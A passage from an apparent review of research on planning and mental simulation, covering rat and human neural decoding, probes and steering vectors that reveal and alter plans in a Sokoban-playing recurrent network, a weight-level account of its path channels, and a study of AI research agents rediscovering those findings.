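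This is direct evidence of decoupling, because the hippocampus represented a place that the rat did not occupy and was not moving towards. The representation is also decoupled in Sterelny's sense, since the rats used the same map to run, to move their own viewpoint and to move an object. The ability doesn't depend on replay, which lasts about a tenth of a second. The rats held these representations for several seconds, and they performed as well when the researchers removed all activity from the bursts in which replay occurs.

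The task provides less evidence of chaining, even though the decoded locations often formed continuous paths. The display changed constantly, so the rat could see where its last pattern of activity had taken it and correct the next one without having to predict that location. The goal was also in view, so the representation was not fully independent of what the rat could see.

Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, used neither a display nor a visible goal. Their six rats stood near the centre of a Y-shaped maze and heard a tone, followed by a reward, when their hippocampus represented a place they could not see, the far end of one arm. Representations of the target were about twice as common as in sessions that rewarded the rats for turning their heads. Between 65 and 75 per cent of the detected representations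 contained only the target or jumped straight to it, and 1 to 4 per cent ran along the arm in sequence. The result shows that an animal can meet the decoupling condition without chaining. It doesn't show that the rats were unable to chain, because they had no reason to represent the intermediate places.

### Stepping through a loop of nine objects

Vikbladh, Russek and Burgess (2024), in *Consolidation of Sequential Planning*, designed a task for people that does require a sequence. Participants learned a one-way loop of nine objects, each with a colour and a category, such as a red animal. They then received offers that named a starting object, a feature that earned points and a feature that ended the sequence. To value an offer, a person had to go round the loop from the starting object until they reached one with the stop feature, adding two points for each object with the rewarded feature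 and subtracting one for every other object. They accepted the offer if they thought the total was positive. The later phases had 81 offers without feedback, 72 of them new, so people could not rely on remembered totals.

The researchers looked for step-by-step simulation in MEG recordings by comparing trials that started from neighbouring objects. Someone who starts at A and steps through the loop thinks of A, B and C, while someone who starts at B thinks of B, C and D. Brain activity at the second step of a trial starting at A should therefore resemble activity at the first step of a trial starting at B. The recordings showed this pattern in people whose choices suggested step-by-step planning. The signal came from the anterior medial temporal lobe, which contains the front of the hippocampus. A week later, it had become stronger in the prefrontal cortex.

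People needed the sequence to answer, so this is better evidence of chaining than replay that might be incidental. But each object has only one successor, so the task doesn't test whether people can represent the outcomes of different actions. Someone could also recite the objects from a memorised list and add up the points, without using one represented object to work out the next.

In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the same task. This network chooses each step of a rollout separately, whereas in Jensen and colleagues' design one decision starts a whole rollout. At each step, the network can query any of the nine objects, and a fixed module returns the object's features and whether it earns points or ends the sequence. Each query carries a small penalty. The trained network queried the next object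 in the loop 97 per cent of the time, and its hidden states showed the same shift by one step.

The agreement is less impressive because the researchers penalised queries about objects outside the correct sequence during the first quarter of training. Without this penalty, the network had trouble learning which queries were useful. The researchers also withheld the reward and stop rules from its input, because it could otherwise have memorised a decision for each offer instead of querying the objects.

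Chen and colleagues' second planning task shows more about how such a network evaluates consequences. Each trial used a new tree of 11 states, and the network could query a state's reward before choosing a path. When a query revealed a positive reward, the network's preference rose for that state and for its parent, the state that leads to it. The preference for the parent rose mainly when the new reward was higher than the value of the parent's other branch, as it would in a planner. When a query revealed a negative reward, only the preference for the queried state fell. Each query also gave the network new information, so it resembled looking at the tree as much as imagining it, whereas Jensen and colleagues' rollouts added no new information about the maze.

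Comparisons with brain recordings are more informative when they include a network that gets the right answer without simulating the intermediate steps. *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation* (Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which monkeys played a version of Pong and had to intercept a ball that disappeared from view. Networks that simulated the hidden ball's position matched activity in the monkeys' frontal cortex better than networks that predicted only where the ball would end up. This supports the idea that the monkeys simulated the ball's path, but the ball's movement did not depend on their actions, so the result does not show whether they simulated the effects of possible actions.

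### Predicting planners and non-planners

Researchers can also use agents with known designs to compare measurements. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned world model. MuZero uses a fixed tree search, while Thinker learns how to use the model. The researchers classified Guez and colleagues' DRC architecture as an implicit planner because its behaviour suggests planning, and IMPALA, an ordinary model-free agent, as a non-planner.

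The researchers then trained separate networks to predict what each agent would do. One task was to predict its next five actions, with no credit unless all five were right. The other was to predict whether, within five steps, the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue square that had no effect on the game. Each predictor received the current state and action, either alone or with information from inside the agent. This information was the imagined sequences of moves and board positions for the explicit planners, and the activations for DRC and IMPALA.

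The accuracy of action prediction rose from 40 to 87 per cent with MuZero's plan. DRC's and IMPALA's activations helped only moderately.

As a second method for DRC and IMPALA, the researchers trained a separate world model and ran a copy of the agent in it for five steps. This method did not use the agents' activations.

| Agent | Does it plan? | Internal state: next five actions | Internal state: blue square | Running a copy of the agent |
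|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes, by design | Large improvement | Large improvement | Not tried |
| Thinker | Yes, by design | Large improvement | Large improvement | Not tried |
| DRC | Suspected from behaviour | Moderate improvement | No improvement | Very accurate |
| IMPALA | Presumed not to | Moderate improvement | No improvement | Very accurate |

Access to internal states distinguishes the explicit planners from the other two agents, but not DRC from IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that activations may improve action prediction either because they contain a plan or because they describe the current board in a form that is easier for the predictor to use. The improvement in predicting IMPALA's actions suggests that the second reason could be enough, even without a plan.

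The blue-square results do not isolate planning either. The researchers trained the world models to reproduce every visible feature of the board, including the blue square. The square never affected the reward for DRC and IMPALA, so their training did not push them to represent it. An agent could plan its route in detail without representing the colour of the squares along it.

Running a copy of the agent predicted DRC and IMPALA equally well because this method tests the researchers' model of the environment, not the agent's. Both agents always took their most probable action, so running a copy in a perfect model of the game would have predicted either one exactly. The same method would also predict the ring maze's lookup table, which simulates nothing. Accurate predictions from this method therefore show only that someone outside the agent can simulate the agent.

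The method was less reliable when the researchers worsened the world model by making it too small, replacing a quarter of the agents' actions with no action, or displaying the character up to one square from its true position. Predictions based on the explicit planners' own plans generally lost less accuracy than predictions made by running copies of DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that a planner can still follow a plan based on faulty predictions, whereas a copied agent may behave oddly on predicted boards unlike any it saw in training. This comparison does not separate planners from non-planners, because the researchers used a different method for each group.

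The format of the internal states may also explain part of the gap between the explicit planners and DRC. The predictor received MuZero's plan as a list of moves and positions, but it had to learn the meaning of DRC's activations from at most 50,000 examples. If DRC stored a plan in a form the predictor could not learn to decode, DRC would look much like IMPALA in this experiment. To find out, researchers have to look for particular parts of a plan in DRC's hidden state and change them.

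## Decoding and altering the plans of a Sokoban agent

The rules of Sokoban determine what a plan inside DRC would have to contain. The agent moves up, down, left or right on an 8-by-8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. If it moves into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. In the version Bush and colleagues used, the agent gains 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target, gains 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.01 for each step. A level ends after at most 120 steps.

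In some Sokoban levels, an agent that takes the nearest reward can no longer solve the level. Suppose a target lies in the entrance to a corridor with a box right next to it, and another box and target lie at the far end. The agent can earn a point at once by pushing the near box onto the near target, but the box then blocks the corridor, and the agent can never reach the far end. To solve the level, it has to push the near box out of the way first. The agent can't correct such mistakes later, and it can't rely on memorised solutions because the test levels are new to it. Sokoban on boards of arbitrary size is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists don't expect any method to solve every level quickly.

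### Thinking time

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM layer keeps its memory in the form of a grid, and each layer of DRC has 32 memory channels for every square of the board. To update the numbers for one square, a layer uses those for the same square and its neighbours, along with a summary of the whole grid. Guez and colleagues got their most reliable results from a network with three such layers, which they ran three times before each move. Each run is a "tick". If i is the current board in encoded form and s is the memory from the previous move, the new memory is

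s′ = f(f(f(s, i), i), i)

where f is one pass through the three layers. The output of the top layer feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, so each move can draw on nine layers of computation in sequence.

This network solved 99 per cent of the test levels, compared with 84 per cent for I2A, an agent that uses a built-in model for rollouts. But a large feed-forward network with no memory solved 96 per cent, so a high success rate is only weak evidence of planning. In a more suggestive test, the researchers gave the network thinking time by making the agent stand still for a few steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same board.

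Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The benefit was larger in levels with longer solutions. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking time, it tended to push its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had none.

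The agent also gained time on its own by walking in circles before it pushed anything, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. When they retrained the agent with an option to stand still that carried a smaller penalty than walking, it stood still for some of the steps it had spent walking, but the total number of steps in these cycles stayed the same. This suggests that the agent paced to delay its next push.

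Extra time might help any network that needs several passes to process a board, even if it doesn't simulate anything. Jensen and colleagues blanked out their agent's rollouts in the maze, but DRC has no built-in rollouts, so Bush and colleagues had to find out what its memory contained.

### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. The network had no explicit world model, which the project's web page, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, defines as anything introduced to approximate the environment's dynamics. The researchers sought a different kind of evidence for each part of their definition of planning. To show that the agent forms plans, they looked for predictions of its future actions or their effects. To show that it evaluates plans, they looked for bad plans that it avoids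 or improves. To show that plans influence its actions, they changed the plans and observed how the agent acted.

They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, because each square of a Sokoban board depends mainly on its neighbours. They therefore gave every square two labels. One states whether the agent will step onto the square again during the level and, if so, from which direction. The other states whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction. In a row of four squares with the agent on the left and a target on the right, the labels would be:

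| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Agent | Box | Empty | Target |
| Agent's next approach | Never | From the left | From the left | Never |
| Next box push | Never | Right | Right | Never |

After the agent's first move, the box is on square 3 and both labels for square 2 become "never". The labels always describe the future, so nobody can assign them until the level is over.

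The smallest probes read the 32 numbers that one layer's main memory holds for one square and predict one of its labels. Bush and colleagues trained them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more. They also trained probes of the same kind on the raw board. Because "never" is the right label for most squares, a probe could be right most of the time without finding any plan. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and gives every label equal weight. A perfect probe scores 1. Averaging the scores they report for the separate labels gives these results, with the best layer shown for the network:

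| What the probe reads | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Network, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network, 3 by 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Raw board, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

A wider view helped the raw-board probes much more than the probes that read the network's memory, so the network seems to store information about each square at that square's position in its memory. The large gap between the two kinds of probe suggests that the network, not the probe, works out where the boxes will go.

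Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of moves in order. They trained larger probes, which read a layer's whole memory, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan is therefore more like a map with arrows than a list, and it often doesn't show which route the agent will follow first. This may be why Chung, Niekum and Krueger found that DRC's activations were only moderately useful for predicting its next five actions.

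### How the plans develop

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes for boxes had fewer mistakes than those for the agent, and later steps usually corrected the mistakes. Over successive ticks, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, and several routes could grow at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which saves work by starting from both ends of a problem.

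To measure the improvement, they gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes. The probes' scores rose over those ticks for both agent and box movements. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, the decoded plan also became longer and more accurate with extra time, and a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. However, these scores measure how closely the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, so a bad plan would also score well if the agent followed it.

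Bush and colleagues used levels built around the corridor problem described above to link the growth of plans to better decisions. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridors were two squares long, two steps when they were ten squares long, and three when they were fourteen. In five examples with the longest corridors, the decoded plan initially had the agent pushing the near box onto the near target. During the thinking steps, a path grew backward from the far end. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan changed and the agent pushed the near box out of the way.

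A search would explain this pattern, but so would the slow spread of information through the network. Each layer mainly combines neighbouring squares, so information about the far box may take longer to reach the entrance of a longer corridor. The decoded paths show a route growing along the corridor, which favours the search explanation, but they come from a handful of levels.

### Missing agents and moving walls

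Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, since a plan for moving boxes shouldn't need one there. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although no action could affect these levels. This is good evidence of decoupling, one of the five conditions for a simulation, because the network represented pushes that could not be carried out. In some of these levels, the plan faded after many steps, and the researchers could not explain why. The network also formed routes in levels with five or six boxes, more than its training levels contained.

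In other levels, the researchers added a wall after the first step to block a route that the network had already planned. In all five examples they show, the decoded plan changed to a longer route around the wall. They also removed a wall to open a shortcut. The plan changed to use the shortcut in three of five examples, while in the other two the agent kept to the longer route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may mark some routes as complete and stop working on them.

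The examples with added walls show that the agent doesn't just follow a stored route, because its plan changes when the route becomes impossible. They don't rule out a reactive process that redraws the arrows whenever the board changes. Five examples of each kind are also too few to show reliably how often the network succeeds.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the decoded plans influence the agent, Bush and colleagues steered the network with vectors from the probes. Each probe has one vector of 32 numbers for each label. Adding the vector for "never" to the network's memory of a square, for instance, should make the network represent that square as one the agent will not use.

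The researchers designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. In some levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by either route. In others, it could push one box to a target by either route. The researchers made 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to get 200. Without interference, the agent took the short route.

At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken that first step or pushed the box off its starting square. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size. The table gives average success rates for five sets of vectors, with standard deviations:

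| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (± 0.5) | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% (± 1.4) | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (± 1.9) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% (± 1.1) | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (± 0.0) | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% (± 2.4) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The probe vectors did better than the random vectors in every case. The random vectors' results varied so much that some probably diverted the agent often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route makes the agent less likely to take it. The difference was clearest in the third layer for boxes, where random vectors almost never worked.

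The "never" vectors make the test easier to pass because they act much like a wall across the short route. When Bush and colleagues added only the direction vectors, success fell, but much less for boxes than for the agent. So for boxes, a direction at the start of a route can often change the whole route even when the short one remains open. The examples of decoded plans fit this, since the network filled in arrows along the rest of the long route. This is evidence of manipulability, though Bush and colleagues do not report how often the decoded plan changed this way.

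### Changing a later step to change the next move

Another experiment used 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without thinking time. Instead of giving it more time, the researchers added the vector for the agent stepping onto the target at the corridor entrance. When the agent has time to think, its planned path eventually grows to include this step. With the vector added, the agent pushed the near box out of the way and solved many of the levels, though the number depended on the layer and the strength of the vector.

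This edit to a later step changed the agent's next action, which we would not expect from a reactive policy that used only the present board. The results also suggest that the layers have different roles. In the second layer, this edit was very successful, while adding a vector for pushing the box aside worked no better than adding random vectors. In the third layer, the box vector was more successful than this edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned steps in the second layer or between the second and third.

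Taufeeque and colleagues tried a stricter test on difficult levels that were not designed for it. They edited only the current square of a box or the agent and checked whether the next action changed as intended. This worked in 49.3 per cent of cases when they edited a box's direction, but in only 7.1 per cent when they edited the agent's. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent's route had been easier to change than a box's. This may be because those levels gave the agent a free choice between two paths, whereas in a difficult level its path has to fit its planned pushes.

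Many of the failed box edits would have pushed a box into a position where it got stuck. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious dead end, the rate for boxes rose to 82.5 per cent. Some of this increase comes from allowing three attempts. The agent also usually returned to a better plan once the editing stopped, which is reasonable for an agent that keeps planning but also shows that changing one square doesn't replace the whole plan.

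### When the plans appear in training

If the agent uses these plans to benefit from thinking time, the plans and the benefit should appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it could solve with five thinking steps than without them. Copies whose plans were easier to decode tended to gain more from the extra time, as did copies whose plans improved more between the first and fifteenth ticks.

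This correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, because a network acquires many abilities early in training, and any two of them may improve together. Later in training, the benefit of thinking time in Taufeeque and colleagues' network kept growing for hard levels but shrank for medium ones. An agent that gains less from extra time may therefore have become better at planning without it.

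Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simpler network, with 24 blocks of layers and no memory from one move to the next. Its box routes became easier to decode up to about the tenth block, and its own movements up to about the sixteenth, as if it first planned the pushes and then worked out how to make them. In two of four example levels, it had a complete plan by the tenth block. Adding probe vectors could also change its route, once the researchers made them four times as strong. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that an agent can form a plan within a single pass through a network. They also make it risky to assume, as Chung, Niekum and Krueger did with IMPALA, that an ordinary model-free agent doesn't plan.

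### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is mostly examples, and Bush and colleagues acknowledge that it is qualitative. In one level, the decoded plan first sends a box through a corridor to the nearest target. This would cut the agent off from another box, and within a few ticks the plan changes to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the plan first sends two boxes to the same target, then redirects one of them to a free target.

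One would expect these changes from an agent that predicts the result of a plan and rejects the plan, but a set of local rules could also produce them. For example, the network might weaken any route that runs into an obstacle and strengthen any route that reaches an unused target, without comparing the outcomes of two plans. The researchers also designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often the network corrects a bad plan in ordinary play.

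Taufeeque and colleagues searched more directly for evaluation but did not find a representation of each plan's value, two rival plans present at the same time, or a mechanism for choosing between them. The benefit of thinking time also did not match the number of positions that a standard search program had to examine in the same levels. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

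This contradicts Bush and colleagues less than it may seem to. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as a choice between competing plans, whereas Bush and colleagues require only that an agent evaluate a plan by predicting its consequences. A network could do this with a single plan that it keeps repairing. The corridor levels support this weaker claim, since the agent gave up an immediate reward once its plan extended far enough. Researchers have to study the network's weights, as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) does, to find out whether the repairs depend on predicted consequences or on local rules.

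### Plans that the agent rejects

The probes have a related weakness, because their labels come from what the agent went on to do. If the agent considers a route and rejects it, the squares along that route get the label "never", just like squares it never considered. When a probe shows arrows along the rejected route, the scoring counts them as errors. Bush and colleagues extrapolate from the routes the agent followed when they interpret such arrows as a plan it is still considering.

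The interventions make this interpretation more plausible. Adding the probe's vectors can make the agent take a route it would otherwise have passed over, so the vectors have the expected effect on such routes too. But if the network stored rejected alternatives in a different form, the probes would miss them. The drawings also show at most one arrow per square for each concept, so they can't show two rival routes that leave the same square in different directions. Taufeeque and colleagues' failure to find rival plans is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their probes had learned from labelled examples of rejected plans.

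The same problem limits the evidence for action dependence. The probes show that the network represents where the boxes will go if the agent acts as it eventually does, but they do not show that it represents where the boxes would go after each of several possible pushes. Researchers can collect the missing labels in Sokoban, because a program can return to any position, make a push that the agent rejected and let the agent play on. They could then train a probe to predict the result from the network's activations before the push. It would have to do better than a probe given the same information about the push, but with the raw board instead of the activations.

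### Could AI researchers find the same plans?

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave Bush and colleagues' research question to six AI agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents could run experiments, write papers and read each other's work. They received the game and a trained Sokoban agent, but not the original paper or internet access. Before the experiment, Du and Chung divided the original paper's results into 11 findings. A finding counted only if the agents' final report stated it and supported it with evidence.

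Over three runs, the group recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings on average, or 75.8 per cent:

| Type of finding | Number of findings | Average recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding future actions and their effects | 4 | 99.1% |
| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9% |
| Changing plans to change behaviour | 3 | 60.5% |

The AI research agents almost always found the decodable plans, so this result does not seem to depend on choices particular to Bush and colleagues. The research agents did not discover that plans grow from both ends, and they found it harder to use what they had decoded to change the Sokoban agent's behaviour. Four other AI research setups recovered only 6.1 to 19.2 per cent of the findings on average, and none of the causal ones.

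The group seems to have benefited from a supervising agent that kept the others on their chosen topics for at least 60 rounds, and from a requirement that every agent regularly review its own work from the viewpoint of an outside expert. Without these two features, recovery fell to 57.9 per cent, with a sharp drop in the causal findings. The agents tended to keep decoding new properties instead of testing the effects of those they had already found.

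An AI program scored the reports, and one of the original paper's authors checked six of them without knowing which system had written each one. Their scores matched on 64 of 66 judgements. Du and Chung cannot rule out that the original paper was in the models' training data, since it appeared in April 2025 and some of that data is more recent. The agents could not have scored by remembering a result alone, because they also had to produce evidence for it. Chung is an author of both papers, and the list of findings follows the original methods closely. One of the three causal findings requires levels with a short and a long route, so a group that demonstrated the same influence in another way would not have received credit.

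## How the Sokoban network's weights build and prune a plan

Probes and steering had not shown how the network makes its plan. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how it does so by reading the weights of the DRC network that members of the same group had trained for their 2024 study. A revised version appeared at a 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

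### Path channels

Each of the network's three layers has 32 memory channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues' probes combined all 32 channels of a layer. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected the channels one at a time and found that most have a recognisable meaning on their own. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means the agent will push a box right from that square. A path is a series of neighbouring squares whose activations each point to the next square.

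| What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of boxes in one direction | 20 |
| Future moves of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Future movements in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unknown | 21 |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels.

Two plans may need the same square, for example when one box has to cross it to the right and another box later has to cross it downwards. The network stores the push to the right in a short-term channel, which covers about the next 10 steps, and the push down in a long-term channel, which covers about 10 to 50 steps ahead. While the first push is pending, its activation blocks the short-term "down" channel on that square. Once the agent has made the push, the new view of the board cancels the activation, and the second push moves from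 the long-term channel into the short-term one. Bush and colleagues' probes identified only the next push on each square, so they could not have found the second plan.

To test whether these channels hold the network's plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory. They replaced a group's activations with the ones the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting from an empty memory. This removed whatever the channels had accumulated over earlier steps but preserved their short-term computations. The number of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent when they did this to all 59 path channels, and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the other 37 channels. A larger group might matter more because of its size, so they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, and the drop was 41.3 per cent. The path channels therefore hold most, but not all, of the memory the network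 needs.

The researchers then edited the channels during 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different action. They counted a success if any of the alternative actions worked, as the 2024 study had done in its more lenient test of probes:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, with the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
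| Agent directions, with the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The agent channels did worse than the box channels because they influence the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included pushes. Edits to the channels for the next action worked at least 98.9 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning, since a reactive policy also has to represent the action it is about to take.

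The weights also show how a plan for the boxes becomes a move. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, and one agent-down channel is a copy of a box-down channel shifted up by one square. Other weights then extend the agent's route to the box. The next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and the output layer reads the move from those channels.

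### From first segment to finished path

A kernel is a small grid of weights, here three by three. It determines how the activations in one channel, on a square and its eight neighbours, affect that square in another channel. The network applies the same kernel at every square, so a kernel can encode a general rule about movement but not a route through a particular level. Taufeeque and colleagues describe an algorithm with five parts:

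1. Starting: weights that read the board detect boxes and targets and mark short segments of path, leading away from each box and towards each target.
2. Extending: a "right" activation on one square produces a "right" activation on the next square to the right. Other kernels work in reverse and extend paths backwards from targets. Separate kernels for turns switch a path from one direction to another, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to go straight until something stops them.
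3. Stopping: extension alone would carry a path past its target or into a wall. Channels that mark fixed features of the level, along with direct input from the board, subtract activation at these places.
4. Pruning: a path that runs into a wall can pick up a strong negative activation there. The kernels that extended the path also carry this negative value back along it.
5. Choosing: short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so the strongest suppresses the rest.

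Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last part in a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one eliminated the other within two steps. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes remained.

The following example shows how pruning and choosing work together, with invented numbers and simpler rules than the network's. A box stands on A, the target is T, and the corridor to the right of B is a dead end:

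```
A  B  C  ■
■  D  ■  ■
■  T  ■  ■
```

The example starts a path only from the box and ignores where the agent has to stand. A path passes its full value to the next square if it goes straight, and half its value if it turns into a free square. If it runs into a wall, its value there becomes −2. A negative value moves back one square per round and adds to the value there, until the sum is no longer negative. If two directions compete on a square, only the stronger counts. Brackets mark a suppressed value.

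| Round | Right at A | Right at B | Right at C | Right at wall | Down at B | Down at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.5) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0.5) | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | (0.5) | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | (0.5) | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The path first goes straight into the dead end because going straight is stronger than turning. The negative value from the wall then removes the last two steps. This lets the turn at B, which had been there since round 2, take effect, and the path continues down to the target. The push from A remains because it is also part of the correct route. If an experimenter changed the −2 to +2, nothing would weaken the steps into the dead end, and the plan would continue through the wall.

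Taufeeque and colleagues ran this experiment on the real network, using a 20-by-20-square level. A path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at one wall and ran into a second wall. Negative activation spread back along this path, and the other branch at the junction grew until it met the path from the box. When they forced the activations around the second wall to be positive, the network kept the failed path and planned a push through the wall.

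The researchers repeated the test in 512 levels, on planned steps that lost more than half their activation at once just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also help to choose between directions and to avoid pushes that leave a box stuck. This is plausible, but they did not separate the cases to check.

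### What the activations value

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a path's activations to a value function because that strength determines which path survives. In their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues more cautiously call it "sort of a value function". The caution is justified because the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length, even though the network lost 0.1 points for every step in training.

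They showed this in a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each missing its last two squares. The network extended both to the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger activation and won. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the shorter one won. The network normally finds short routes because it extends every path at about the same speed, so the shortest usually connects first.

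The evidence for evaluation, part of the fifth condition, is therefore mixed. The network does discard paths because they lead into walls. But among paths that reach a target, it seems to select the one that arrives first or most strongly, without comparing how many moves each would take. The 2024 study looked for a value attached to each complete plan and found none, possibly because the network's values belong to squares and directions.

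### Larger boards and other networks

If the kernels encode general rules about movement, they should also work on boards much larger than the 10-by-10 ones (including the outer walls) used in training. To test this, the researchers replaced the network's output layer, which accepts only one board size, with a small probe that reads the next action from the memory. The network solved the level with the backtracking path at 20 by 20 squares but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. Drawings of its channels showed that it failed because each extension of a path weakened the activation a little, so paths faded out after 10 to 15 squares.

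Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved the 40-by-40 version, which has 16 times the area of a training level. It also solved a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 before. A factor of 1.4 was too high for the 40-by-40 level. The plan got caught in a loop that the network could not prune, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. Scaling only the path-channel kernels, or all the network's weights, worked less well.

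The repair is strong evidence for the explanation of the failure, because the researchers only made the signal last longer and changed no rule about movement. It also supports the claim that the network builds plans by chaining small steps. The network applied the same steps many more times in a row than any training level required, so it can't have been recalling whole routes.

The researchers examined four more DRC networks trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method labelled a channel as a path channel if the channel predicted future movements well enough. In each network, it found 28 to 36 path channels for box and agent movements, including two to five long-term ones. All four networks had kernels that extend paths forwards and backwards, and most had the pattern of inhibition between directions. In the main network, this inhibition had appeared after about 19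 million of the 2 billion training steps. So the mechanism is not specific to one training run, but all five networks have the same architecture, and a network of another type might plan differently.

### Simulation or route-finding?

Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels a transition model because they encode how a move changes a position, but the abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes them only as "part of a learned transition model". If the model has to cover only the position of one box, the kernels meet the condition of action dependence. When a push would move the box one square to the right, the kernel moves the activation one square to the right, and the stopping signals prevent pushes into walls. A model of the whole board would also have to represent that the push frees the box's old square and blocks its new one, which may open or close routes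 for the agent and the other boxes. No one has shown that the network computes these changes, and Taufeeque and colleagues write that it considers each box separately and has no unified representation of the state.

The case for calling this simulation starts from the fact that nobody simulates everything. Craik required a model to match what it represents only in the respects that matter, and someone who imagines carrying a sofa through a door needn't imagine the rest of the house. For a box on its way to a target, the box's position matters most. The network represents pushes the agent hasn't made, derives each position from the one before, and does so in layouts it has never seen. The wall experiment also supports manipulability, because changing one represented value changed the path that followed from it in a way the experimenters could predict. The plan also determines what the agent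 does. Together, these findings cover most of the five conditions, none of which requires the network to represent the complete board.

Supporters of this reading can add that the network's plans have an order in time. The short-term and long-term channels show that one box must cross a square before another, which a route drawn on a map would not show. Bush and colleagues also saw the network give up a short route on which the pushed box would have blocked a corridor. To reject the route for this reason, the network would have to account for how the push changes the board.

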